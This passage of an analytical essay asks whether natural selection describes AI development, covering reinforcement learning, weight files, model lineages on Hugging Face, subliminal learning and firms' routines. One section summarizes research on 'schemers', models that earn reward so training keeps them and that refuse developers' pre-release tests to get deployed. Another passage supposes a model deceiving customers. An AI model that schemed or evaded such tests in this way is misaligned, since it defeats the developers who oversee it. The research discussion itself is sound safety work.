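Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, has the same form. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having disease A and a 25% chance each of B and C. A test comes back positive, as it does for 10% of people with A, 20% with B and 40% with C. The probabilities become 25%, 25% and 50%, just as in the table. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, describes Bayesian updating as selection without variation, since the rule never adds a hypothesis that wasn't there at the start. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a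 Process of Causal Inference*, adds that the match no longer holds when the equation includes mutation.

Multiplicative-weights learning is also related to the replicator equation. A learner assigns each option a share and, after each round, multiplies that share by 1 + ηℓ, where ℓ is the option's payoff and η sets how fast the learner reacts. It then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. With the shares and scores in the table and η at 0.1, one round gives 45.8%, 25% and 29.2%, a smaller move in the same direction. *Making the most of potential* shows that the rule becomes exactly the replicator equation as η grows without limit. But *Game changing mutation* warns that the rule does not approximate replicator dynamics in the regime for which theorists prove that a learner will have low regret.

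The equation describes anything that grows in proportion to its current size and its relative success, so a process can fit it without being natural selection. For example, it fits a doctor's reasoning about which disease a patient has, but no one would say that the diseases reproduce in the doctor's mind.

### Does reinforcement learning select behaviours?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Some simple versions reduce to the replicator equation. Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that one such learning rule converges to the equation over any fixed period as the learning steps shrink. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) restates this result for modern reinforcement learning.

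The methods developers use on language models fit less well. A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. When training adjusts the logits by ordinary gradient ascent, the size of each adjustment depends on the answer's current probability as well as its reward. With the three answers above, a very small step takes probability from the bare answer and gives five-sixths of it to the full solution and one-sixth to the answer with a reason. Under the replicator equation, the probability of the answer with a reason would not change, because its reward is only average. A good answer that the model rarely gives also spreads more slowly than the equation predicts. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) therefore treats the replicator equation as an idealisation of this kind of training.

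Reinforcement learning doesn't follow the replicator equation exactly, but neither do animal populations, so the imperfect fit doesn't settle whether it is natural selection. The case for calling it literal selection is that answers vary, some lead to more answers like themselves, and later answers resemble the successful earlier ones. This is especially clear in fine-tuning on the best answers, because the developer keeps the answers themselves and the model learns to reproduce them.

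The case against is that natural selection changes a population, whereas training changes the probabilities of a model's answers. An answer with a 25% probability may never have occurred, so it may have no copies. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, as climbing the slope of the expected reward. If the slope were known exactly, a program could in principle improve the model without the model ever answering a question, though in practice the slope has to be estimated from answers the model has given. Answers also depend on the same weights, so rewarding one can change the probability of thousands of others that nobody scored.

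It seems reasonable to call fine-tuning on selected answers literal selection and to treat other reinforcement learning as a borderline case. In both cases, the variation is in one model's behaviour, which does not mean that models themselves are under selection. Quintin Pope and Steven Byrnes, who have debated the evolution analogy on the forum LessWrong, both compare training to how an animal learns during its life. Evolution shaped the genomes that determine how brains learn, but most of what brains learn comes from experience. On that comparison, the closest counterpart to evolution is the search for better training recipes.

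### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, apply the idea of selection to "cognitive patterns", which are computations within an AI that influence what it does. They treat the AI's decisions as the product of many such patterns. In one of their examples, a robot has a pattern that makes it reach for rubbish whenever it sees some. If reaching for rubbish earns reward, training strengthens the circuits responsible, and the pattern gains influence. One could measure that influence by disabling the pattern and seeing how much the probabilities of the robot's actions change.

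The model's main prediction is that AIs will tend to have patterns whose behaviour causes those same patterns to gain influence. To apply it, an analyst draws a diagram of what leads to what, for instance from writing code, to passing tests, to earning reward, to shaping the AI's behaviour after release. The analyst then asks which motivations would do best in that diagram. Mallen and Shlegeris find three kinds that could do equally well:

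- Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence over the AI's later behaviour, for its own sake.
- Schemers want something else in the long run, such as power, and earn reward so that training will leave them in place.
- Kludges are bundles of narrower habits, such as wanting to pass tests and wanting to please the user, that together happen to earn the maximum.

All three would behave alike in training but could behave very differently after release. This matters for the claim that selection produces self-serving traits, because selection by reward cannot favor scheming, which is obviously self-serving, over kludges, some of which may be harmless. Which of the three develops depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call the prior, meaning everything other than reward that makes a pattern more or less likely, including the text the model first learned from and how simple the pattern is. They suspect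 that many current models finish training without learning certain forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, because the models never happened to try them.

Developers then apply a second filter by testing the trained model before they release it. They might credibly offer it a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that cares only about reward would accept and so reveal its motivation, and the developers could retrain it. A capable schemer would be more likely to refuse, because it wants to be released. Testing therefore favours the intended motivations if developers can detect schemers, but otherwise may favour schemers.

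The term "selection" applies more loosely here than to population-based training. A pattern's influence is a matter of degree, and a stronger pattern has not made more copies of itself. The minimal definition counts being kept as well as being copied, so strengthening some patterns at the expense of others might still qualify. But a training step can also build a pattern that didn't exist before, which is transmission change. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their model will not predict much if each step depends heavily on the patterns already present. For instance, an AI punished early for one kind of cheating might never discover a subtler kind that would be rewarded. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, identifies a larger omission: an AI might change its motivations by reflecting on them, and this could matter more than anything that training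 selects.

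## What is a unit of selection, and do model weights qualify?

Training produces a file of weights, which people can then copy, publish, alter or delete. If selection acts on AI systems after training, this file is the most obvious thing for it to act on. Biologists call a thing that selection acts on a unit of selection, and for decades they have disagreed about whether the units in nature are genes, organisms, groups or species. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), thinks they were often answering different questions.

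Lloyd separates four questions: what interacts with the environment, what passes on its structure in copies, what acquires adaptations, and what benefits in the long run. A herd of deer shows how the answers can differ. Faster deer escape predators more often and leave more offspring, which tend to be fast too. The deer interacts with the environment, because a wolf catches a whole animal, and the deer also acquires adaptations, such as legs suited to running. The gene passes on its structure in copies, since a deer never makes a copy of itself. Richard Dawkins's answer to the last question is also the gene, because a deer lives for a few years while copies of its genes may last for millions.

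Suárez and Lloyd (2023), in *Units of Selection*, count at least three separate concepts that the phrase "unit of selection" can refer to. One thing can fit two of these concepts, but showing that it fits one doesn't show that it fits another. The biologist John Maynard Smith wrote in 2001 that Lloyd was right about the source of the confusion, and that he feared it would not easily end.

### Replicators, interactors and reproducers

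Dawkins introduced two of the standard terms in the 1970s. A replicator is anything that is copied, whoever or whatever makes the copies, and a vehicle is a body, such as a deer, that houses replicators and helps to propagate them. In 1980 the philosopher David Hull pointed out that Dawkins's replicators had two roles, producing copies and influencing their own survival. Hull kept "replicator" for an entity that passes on its structure directly, and introduced "interactor" for one that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, so that some replicators spread more than others. Unlike a vehicle, an interactor need not be a body that houses replicators, and Lloyd's candidates range from single genes to species.

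Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, argue that interactors, not replicators, are the causal unit of selection. When wolves hunt deer, for example, selection acts on the deer, and gene counts record the result. By the same reasoning, download figures for files of weights could record the outcome of selection without identifying what it acted on.

The philosopher James Griesemer prefers the term "reproducer" to "replicator", which he thinks is too narrow because it leaves out how offspring develop. Griesemer (2013), in *Scaffolded Development*, describes reproducers as units in which heredity and development are entwined, and he requires material overlap, meaning that some of the parent's matter goes into the offspring. A dividing cell meets this requirement, but Godfrey-Smith objects that retroviruses plainly reproduce without meeting it. A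 retrovirus copies its genes into a host cell's DNA, and the cell then builds new viruses from its own materials. Godfrey-Smith requires only that we can tell who came from whom, and roughly where one individual ends and the next begins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griesemer replies that strands of genetic material do pair up physically while the virus is copying itself.

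When someone downloads a model, no part of the old disk goes into the new one, and the copy is complete as soon as the download finishes, so it doesn't develop. Griesemer's definition therefore seems to exclude weights, while Godfrey-Smith's includes them.

Godfrey-Smith also sorts reproducers by what does the reproducing. A bacterium is a simple reproducer because it uses its own machinery. An animal or an ant colony is a collective reproducer, since its parts can also reproduce. A virus is a scaffolded reproducer because it carries instructions that a cell copies. Weights are scaffolded reproducers too, because computers copy them, usually when a person gives the command.

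Ben Turtel, in *Darwin’s LLMs*, uses viruses to answer the objection that AI models cannot evolve because they depend on people and hardware. Viruses cannot reproduce without a host, yet they evolve faster than most cellular life. A unit of selection can therefore depend on something else to reproduce. But the example does not show that weights would evolve as viruses do, because people usually have a preference about which model to copy, while cells do not choose which viruses to copy.

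### A test for any candidate

Lloyd's questions can serve as a test of weights or anything else, if each comes with a condition that a candidate could fail:

1. **Copying:** later examples get their structure from earlier ones, and an observer can tell which came from which.
2. **Interaction:** the candidate meets its environment as a whole, and differences in its traits affect what gets copied or kept.
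3. **Adaptation:** repeated selection among such things has built up features beyond the original range of variation.
4. **Long-term benefit:** lines of its copies last while the things that carried them come and go.

A candidate does not have to meet all four. Deer fail the first and genes usually fail the second, but together they make up an ordinary case of natural selection. Anyone who calls something a unit of selection therefore needs to say which role it plays.

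The third condition is strict because "adaptation" has two meanings. It can loosely mean anything that results from selection, or, in the engineering sense, a new design built up from small modifications. Dark peppered moths became more common when industry changed their surroundings, but they already existed, so their spread is an adaptation only in the loose sense. Lloyd contrasts them with Darwin's finches, whose beaks are adaptations in both senses because they took on new shapes, suited to particular seeds, as selection went on. Lewontin's three conditions require neither kind of adaptation, so selection can act on a population without giving its members any new design.

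### How weights get copied and changed

Weights meet the copying condition better than genes do. Cells rarely miscopy a base pair, but a human cell copies about six billion each time it divides, and many divisions separate one generation from the next. So a child is typically born with several dozen mutations that neither parent had. Such errors are a main source of new genetic variants.

Copying files of weights does not produce variants, because computers catch copying errors. A program can calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit in a file, before and after sending the file, and send it again if the numbers differ. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book on machines that build copies of themselves, calls things that multiply and produce their own kind "units of selection", but counts them as "units of evolution" only if copying is sometimes inexact. Otherwise,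 selection can only filter the existing kinds. The book proposes exact digital copying as a way to prevent such machines from evolving.

New variants of weights come from deliberate changes rather than copying errors. People fine-tune models, train adapters (small files of extra weights that work alongside the original and leave it unchanged), and quantize models, which means rounding the weights to make the file smaller. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 leaves only 16 possible values and cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. Quantization is the closest of these to miscopying because it loses information, but people choose to do it, and the same method applied to the same file always gives the same result.

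Developers can also merge models. In the simplest method, they average the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same original. If a weight was 1.0 in the original, and one developer's training raised it to 1.2 while the other's left it alone, the merged model has 1.1. Merging resembles sexual reproduction in that the new model has two parents, but averaging dilutes what each parent contributes. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised this difficulty against Darwin in 1867. If offspring are always the average of their parents, a rare improvement fades as it spreads, and with random mating a population loses half its variance every generation. Genes avoid this problem because offspring inherit them whole. Some merging methods also avoid it by taking entire layers from one model and the rest from another.

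### The file, or a pattern within it?

Turtel agrees that weights carry replicators, but he thinks the replicators are the traits and patterns of weights that make a model more likely to be copied, not the whole model. This follows Dawkins, who identified the gene rather than the organism as the replicator.

The case for genes as the unit of selection depends on how animals reproduce. Sex breaks up each parent's combination of genes, so the individual genes last but the combination does not. A table in the Encyclopedia of Life Sciences' *Selection* (2001) rates the fidelity of inheritance as very high for genes, medium for chromosomes and low for whole genotypes. Copying a model's weights, by contrast, keeps the whole combination intact, so the pattern that makes the model good at programming is copied along with the pattern that makes it apologise.

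The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar debate in genetics. Genes that tend to be inherited together do not count as separate replicators, because they do not behave as separate units in reproduction. Similarly, all the patterns in a model's weights are copied together until people merge or retrain the model, so in plain copying the replicator is the whole weight file.

Turtel's view fits better over several generations of fine-tuning. Further training overwrites some patterns and leaves others, so a pattern could outlast any one file that contains it. An adapter is a clearer example, since people store, share and copy it separately from the model it modifies. Turtel also mentions experiments in which a model with a preference for owls passed it on through training data made up only of numbers, so traits can sometimes spread without anyone copying weights.

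But this view is hard to test, because showing that a pattern has been copied requires finding the same pattern in two files, and a single weight can contribute to many behaviours at once. Defining the replicator as whatever makes a model more likely to be copied also risks circularity, since every replicator would then help its model get copied by definition. A researcher would have to identify the pattern first, for instance by finding the weights responsible for refusing requests, and only then check whether models containing it spread faster.

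Whether weights meet the interaction condition depends on who is choosing. A developer looking for a model to build on may test several published files and download one. The file's own traits affect that choice, including its size, because a model that doesn't fit in the computer's memory is useless. In this setting the weights come close to being interactor and replicator at once. An office worker who asks an assistant to summarise a contract is using a running system, whose prompt and tools the owner can replace without changing the weights. If the summary is bad, the cause may be the prompt or tools rather than the weights. In this setting the running system is more like the interactor, as the deer is, and the weights are more like the deer's genes.

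### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest study of how models descend from one another. It uses data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them.

A developer who uploads a modified model can add a tag naming the model it came from. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to link parent models to their children and build family trees. One tree begins with Granite 3.1, an IBM language model. Five of its 18 children were fine-tunes, and the other 13 were quantized versions. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, but the family grew to 147 models over five generations.

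To measure resemblance, they compared the models' metadata, a short structured text listing details such as a model's licence, task, languages and software library. They counted the terms in each text, gave rare terms more weight, and scored pairs of models from 0, for no terms in common, to 1, for the same terms in the same proportions. They restricted this analysis to fine-tuning. They excluded merges so that each model had one parent, and excluded adapters and quantized versions because these seldom have descendants. That left 191,072 parent-child pairs and nearly 120 million sibling pairs, from which they drew samples.

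Members of the same family were much more alike than models picked at random, and resemblance weakened as more generations separated them, as heredity would predict. But siblings were, on average, more like each other than like their parent, which random mutation would not produce. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each of its two children changes 10 of them at random. Each child still shares 90 traits with its parent, but the siblings share only about 81 with each other, because they have mostly changed different ones. For the siblings to be more alike than parent and child, about half or more of their changes must be the same. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutations are fast and directed. They found the same general pattern with other measures of similarity and with the longer descriptions called model cards.

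They then looked at which traits changed and in which direction. They call these trends "drifts", although the trends are systematic rather than random.

Licences changed in about 15% of 320,065 links between parent and child models. For each pair of common licences, the researchers checked which one more often replaced the other. They then put the licences in a single order, with later ones tending to replace earlier ones, that fitted 132 of 140 pairs. Licences with commercial or other restrictions, such as those for Google's Gemma and several versions of Meta's Llama, came early in the order, and permissive licences mostly came later. Switching from a restrictive licence to a permissive one may often break the original terms. For example, the Gemma licence requires anyone who shares a modified version to include the agreement, and it restricts sexually explicit uses. The licences that most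 often replace it, Apache 2.0 and MIT, contain no such provisions.

Fine-tuned models also had fewer listed languages than their parents, and increasingly the only one was English. The task changed in 23% of parent-child links, usually from general-purpose work, such as filling in missing words, towards translation or writing text, and then towards classification. A parent's model card was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

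For these traits, the study shows that published models meet Lewontin's condition that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. It is weaker evidence about heredity in the weights, because metadata only describes a model. A licence, for example, is a legal choice that the weights don't determine. Siblings may also look alike partly because the same training software filled in the same metadata fields. Laufer and colleagues note that they could count only the relationships that developers had recorded, and that changes to the website affect what developers report. Finding out whether a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's tendency to refuse or flatter would require testing the models themselves.

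The study does not establish selection. Laufer and colleagues hypothesize that the trends reflect pressures from the market and from developers' habits. Such pressures can change traits even when no variant has more children than another. For example, 1,000 models with restrictive licences and 1,000 with permissive ones might each have exactly one child. If 15% of the restrictive models' children switch to a permissive licence, and none switch the other way, the permissive share rises from 50% to 57.5% in one generation. Every model is equally fit, so the covariance term in the Price equation is zero and the whole change belongs to the transmission term. The reported trends also belong to the transmission term, because they are differences between parents and children. To find selection, a researcher would have to compare models of similar size, skill and age, and see whether those with permissive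 licences have more children.

Reproduction on Hugging Face is unequal enough for selection to matter. The 191,072 fine-tuned models include 120 million pairs of siblings, or about 1,250 siblings per model on average, so a few parents must account for a very large share of the offspring. But the reasons for their success are hard to separate. Laufer and colleagues found that models with a DOI, the permanent identifier scholars use to cite documents, had 29 times as many downloads as models without one. A DOI may make a model look trustworthy, or people may assign DOIs to models that are already popular.

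The same counts suggest that repeated selection among files has had little opportunity to build new designs. Only about 21% of the fine-tuned models had a recorded grandparent, and about 6% had a great-grandparent. Some lines in the wider collection, which includes merges, run to nearly 40 generations, but most stop after one. Training can produce an elaborate ability in a single generation. When a model with that ability then becomes popular, selection is spreading an ability that already exists, which is closer to the case of the dark moths than to that of the finches' beaks.

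Merges were much rarer than the other kinds of derivative. If they become common, Laufer and colleagues expect that nearly all the models on the site could become connected in one network. Patterns within the weights would then have more chance to spread separately from the files they began in, which would strengthen Turtel's case.

### Drexler's objection

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), which he revised in 2026 as *The Resource Frame*, that selection acts on AI parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". He thinks people who expect AI systems to behave like evolved creatures are mistaken about this. Developers keep parameters that reduce training errors, architectures that learn efficiently, and procedures that reliably give useful results. They do not train a system to preserve itself.

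An animal has to survive long enough to reproduce, so the need to survive has shaped its traits. A developer, by contrast, can assemble an AI system for one task and discard it afterwards. Drexler adds that a single product may combine dozens of models, each used only when needed, with no lasting entity that selection could preserve.

His contrast mixes two of Lloyd's questions, what the replicator is and what the interactor is. Developers copy or reuse parameters, architectures and procedures, so these are candidate replicators. Whole systems facing survival pressures would be interactors. Copying parameters doesn't show that whole systems escape selection, just as wolves still catch whole deer even though deer pass on only their genes.

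Whole systems succeed and fail. If a bank tries two assistants and cancels its contract for one, it has rejected the entire product, however many models were inside. An interactor only has to interact with its environment as a cohesive whole, and Lloyd allows that a group of organisms, or even a cluster of interacting species, can qualify. Drexler's point about combined systems still shows that the link between interactor and replicator can be loose. A deer's success spreads the genes it carries, but the owner of a successful AI product can replace one of its models the next day and keep the rest.

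Drexler's argument about adaptation is stronger. An animal's drive to survive is an adaptation in the engineering sense. Building one would take many rounds of selection, and the shallow family trees on Hugging Face give no sign of them. His argument from training objectives is weaker, because deer evolved a survival drive without anyone setting survival as an objective. Selection requires only that some variants last longer because of their traits. If users protested whenever the owner of a particularly charming model tried to retire it, that model would stay in service longer, and successors made from its weights might be charming too. Drexler accepts that some ways of deploying AI might lead to self-preserving behaviour, and that models can pick it up by imitating people. He denies only that current development produces survival drives by default.

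In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes Drexler to support a claim about long-term benefit. Genes have interests, in Boudry's sense, because their future numbers depend on their effects. A deployed language model that deceives somebody has no such stake, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception works.

Dawkins distinguished germ-line replicators, such as the DNA in a chicken's egg, which can have an endless line of descendants, from dead-end ones, such as the DNA in its wing. The copy of a model's weights running on a server that answers customers usually seems to be a dead end, like the DNA in the wing. But a wing that works well helps the bird lay more eggs. Similarly, if deceiving customers kept them subscribed, the owner would have a reason to keep the stored file of weights and train a successor from it, so the file's future could depend on the deception even though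 the running copy's did not. If the developer instead starts the next model from random values, the old file leaves no copy of itself in the new one, even if it kept many customers. Anything that lasts must then be something the developer carried over, such as the training recipe.

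## Could training recipes, or the firms that use them, be the units?

A developer that starts a new model from random weights usually keeps most of the previous model's architecture, the code that filters the data, and the settings that kept earlier training runs stable. Other developers reuse these too. Google researchers published the transformer architecture in 2017, and nearly every language model in use today is built on it, though none of them needed the first transformer's weights.

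*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains what made the transformer worth copying. Earlier networks passed information along a text one step at a time. In a transformer, each token (a word or a fragment of one) can draw directly on every token before it, through an operation called attention, so computers can process a whole text in parallel during training. But doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens, and many later changes to the architecture are attempts to reduce this computation.

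### The history of mixture-of-experts layers

A second design, the mixture-of-experts layer, has been passed on for even longer. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, traces it to 1991, when Robert Jacobs and colleagues combined several small networks, the experts, with another network that decided how much each expert's answer should count. Every expert had to process every input, so doubling the number of experts roughly doubled the computation. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google had the deciding network, now called the router, pick only a few experts for each input. A model could then have many more weights without needing much more computation per word. Later developers kept this idea and changed other things:

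| Design | Developer | What changed | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GShard (2020) | Google | Put the experts inside a transformer and spread them over 2,048 chips | To train a model with over 600 billion weights |
| Switch Transformer (2021) | Google | One expert per token instead of two | Less traffic between chips |
| Mixtral (2023) | Mistral | No new kind of router; published the weights | To offer a general-purpose model that anyone could run |
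| DeepSeekMoE (2024) | DeepSeek | More and smaller experts, plus some that process every token | Large experts kept learning the same common knowledge |
| Qwen3 (2025) | Alibaba | Kept the small experts, dropped the ones that process every token | A different way of balancing the load made them unnecessary |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot | 384 experts, of which each token uses 8 | More capacity for the same computation |

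Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32.6 billion, about 3%, for any one token. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, also from 2025, has 128 experts and uses four for each token. American, French and Chinese companies have all used this mixture-of-experts design, and none of them had to start from another's weights. Their engineers could read a paper or inspect a published model, write their own version and change what they disliked. Copying a design this way is much less exact than copying a file, but the router, the experts and the step that combines their answers are recognisable in every version.

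Recipes thus meet the copying condition of the test for units of selection. They also do well on long-term benefit, since the design has lasted 35 years. But they do not interact with the environment directly, because customers use the model, not the recipe that produced it. A recipe is therefore a candidate replicator, like a gene, and the model or product is its interactor.

Recipes also fit the engineering sense of adaptation better than weights do. In mixture-of-experts models, using only a few experts at a time saved computation, but it caused the router to overload popular experts and leave others almost untrained. Developers added penalties for uneven use, then found that spreading experts over many chips created a communication bottleneck, and redesigned the layer again. Each change addressed a problem left by the previous one. However, developers made these changes deliberately,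 so the accumulated improvements do not by themselves show that selection was responsible.

Some evidence suggests that developers dropped variants because of the variants' own traits. Two designs from the early 2020s, BASE Layers and Expert Choice, guaranteed every expert an equal share of the work by assigning a whole batch of tokens at once, which is awkward for a chatbot that has to produce one token after another. Li says this is why they did not replace the simpler router. If he is right, there was selection *for* suitability to generating text, not merely selection of whatever a successful company happened to use. But he also warns against judging architectures by comparing the abilities of models from different papers, because the models also differ in data, training time and later fine-tuning. A layer could spread because it works, or because the company that used it had excellent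 data and its rivals copied everything they could see.

### Tangled lines of descent

Training recipes spread in all three of the ways that Boudry and Friederich distinguish. In vertical transmission, traits pass from parents to offspring. Animals inherit their genes this way, from one or two parents, so their lines of descent form a tree. In horizontal transmission, traits pass between contemporaries, and in oblique transmission, they come from members of an older generation who are not the parents. Kimi K2, for example, came from a company that had already made models, but its router descends from work at Google and its small experts resemble DeepSeek's. Li therefore arranges the history as a graph of dependencies, in which later designs can combine branches, rather than as a series of generations.

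Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection acts less strongly on AI when companies borrow improvements from each other. If a company's improvement brings it customers for years, the company can release more models, and their other traits spread along with the improvement. But if rivals copy the improvement within months, the company gains little and those other traits become no more common than before, because the improvement no longer favours one line of descent over others.

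One reply draws on bacteria, which often carry genes on plasmids, small rings of DNA that can pass from one cell to another, even between species. When a hospital uses an antibiotic, cells with a resistance gene survive and the rest die, and the survivors pass the gene to their neighbours as well as to their offspring. The cells' family tree becomes a poor guide to which of them are resistant, but the gene has still spread by natural selection. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention that such transfer is especially common in bacteria and similar microbes.

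Another reply draws on human culture. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) points out that tools and practices spread horizontally as people learn from one another, yet many still evolve by a process resembling Darwin's, with variation, unequal adoption and inheritance. Languages, for example, often borrow words from their neighbours, and some of those words replace older ones.

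The two sides are partly counting different things, as the Price equation shows. Suppose four companies have one model each, and only one of the models uses a mixture of experts. Each company releases one successor, and two of the other three companies copy the design, so the share of models using it rises from 25% to 75%. If every model counts as the offspring of its own company's previous model, each has exactly one successor. The covariance term is then zero, and the whole rise of 50 percentage points is transmission change. If an analyst tracks layers instead of models, the mixture-of-experts layer has three copies in the next generation, one of the ordinary layers has one, and the other two have none. The covariance term is then 50 percentage points, and transmission change is zero.

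Both calculations are correct. Horizontal transmission weakens selection on whole models and on the companies' lines of descent, but it can strengthen selection on the parts that are copied, if they remain useful in their new setting. A mixture-of-experts layer saves computation in almost any large transformer, while a learning rate that suits one network may ruin another.

Copying has not made all recipes alike. Tan and colleagues inventoried 59 model releases from 14 families, up to September 2026, and found that attention designs had become more diverse. More models now combine several kinds of attention in different layers, and the 11 leading open models they compared still differed from one another. The inventory covers only what companies disclose. Secrecy also limits horizontal transmission, because a rival can copy a published layer immediately but has to guess what is in a private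 data set.

### Distillation as heredity

Traits can also pass between models by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. The student may have a different architecture and come from a different company, and its developer needs the teacher's outputs but not its weights or recipe. Traits pass to a descendant when a company trains a small model on answers from its own large one, and between contemporaries when it trains on a rival's answers.

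In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can inherit traits that its teacher's outputs don't reveal, an effect they named subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any reply that contained anything other than numbers and trained a student on the rest. The instruction was not in the student's training data, but when asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's more often than it had before training. The experiment worked with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and, for a few animals, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Lists of numbers gave the strongest effect, but code and written reasoning also transmitted the preference.

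In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the number experiment with Qwen2.5 and other open models. They trained each student on 10,000 lists of three-digit numbers, then asked it 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each. Qwen2.5 normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers, but in up to 50.4% after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. But the figure fell to 19.9% when the student's system prompt, which had named Qwen during training, named ChatGPT during the questions. The effect also depended on the size of the trained adapter, and it vanished when the researchers trained all the student's weights.

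Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed from teacher to student only when both shared a base model, and so started from the same weights. They also gave a mathematical argument for why this happens. If two networks start out identical and one changes slightly, training the other to match its outputs, on almost any material, tends to change it in the same direction. This doesn't hold for networks with different starting weights, so training one to imitate the other's lists of numbers doesn't make it particularly likely to prefer owls.

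Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) proposed a more specific mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling a model to love owls shifts its internal activity by roughly the same amount in the same direction whatever the topic, including when it writes numbers. A student that imitates those numbers learns a similar shift, which then affects its answers about animals. When the researchers reversed the shift inside trained students, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. The mechanism also explains why the teacher and student need to share a base model, since different models represent the same idea with different patterns of activity. A shift taken from a model called OLMo made numbers written by a Qwen teacher harder to predict.

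Later work shows that the barrier between models is leaky. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small models that differ from one another in known ways. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a comparison group, whose teachers had no special preference, and by how much:

| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Median gain among those students |
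| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All these effects were too frequent to be chance, so a shared base model is not necessary, but it makes a very large difference. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer while training all the student's weights, contrary to what Nief and colleagues had found. When the student wrote the text itself and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Companies increasingly use this form of distillation. In these experiments, though, the probabilities could include those for animal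 names, which reveal the preference more directly than numbers do. Most of the detailed experiments used a model with only 160 million weights, so the size of the effect in commercial models is uncertain.

Students also resemble their teachers less exactly than the first experiments suggested. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) instructed some teachers to hate cats. Those teachers' students named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. They had inherited the focus on cats without the hatred. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student may acquire a trait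 related to the teacher's instead of the same one. In terms of the Price equation, these differences are transmission change that no developer intended.

Distillation therefore seems to let models inherit traits in two ways. Skills and manners that are visible in the outputs, such as a way of setting out a proof, can pass to almost any capable student. Hidden preferences pass mainly between closely related models, so they are likely to stay within a model family even while visible traits move freely between companies. If many developers distilled one popular model into others from the same family, its hidden traits could become common even though they hadn't made it popular, which would be selection *of* those traits but not selection *for* them.

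### Firms and their routines

Companies usually choose the recipes and teachers. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described companies as carriers of routines, meaning their regular ways of producing goods, hiring people, setting prices and doing research. Routines persist because staff teach them to newcomers and because changing them is costly. A company that makes a profit can expand and apply its routines on a larger scale, while one that makes a loss must shrink or search for better routines. Nelson and Winter compared routines to genes, but they did not claim that companies are just like organisms, and they readily accepted that routines can pass on improvements acquired along the way.

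In units-of-selection terms, the company is the interactor and its routines are the replicators. This fits AI developers fairly well. Their routines include training recipes, methods for choosing data, and rules about how long to test a model before release. Customers, investors and regulators deal with the company as a whole, and its income determines how much computing power its recipes get.

For example, two laboratories might each spend $100 million a year, and the first might test every model for three months while the second tests for a week. If the first laboratory's spending grows by 20% a year and the second's by 50%, then after five years they spend about $249 million and $759 million a year. The laboratory that tests briefly now accounts for 75% of the spending instead of half. This would be selection for brief testing only if faster releases caused the faster growth. With two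 laboratories, it would be hard to tell, since one lucky contract could produce the same figures.

Companies can also switch routines without any company growing or failing. If the careful laboratory saw its rival's profits and cut its own tests to a week, that would be transmission change, made by people who had compared the results. Staff who move between companies also take routines with them.

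The laboratories in the example have no offspring, which is a bigger difficulty. They only grow or shrink, and Rainey writes that businesses "do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense". A partial exception is when employees leave one company to found another that resembles it, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic in 2021 and brought their experience with them. But such events are rare, and the founders often leave because they want to do things differently.

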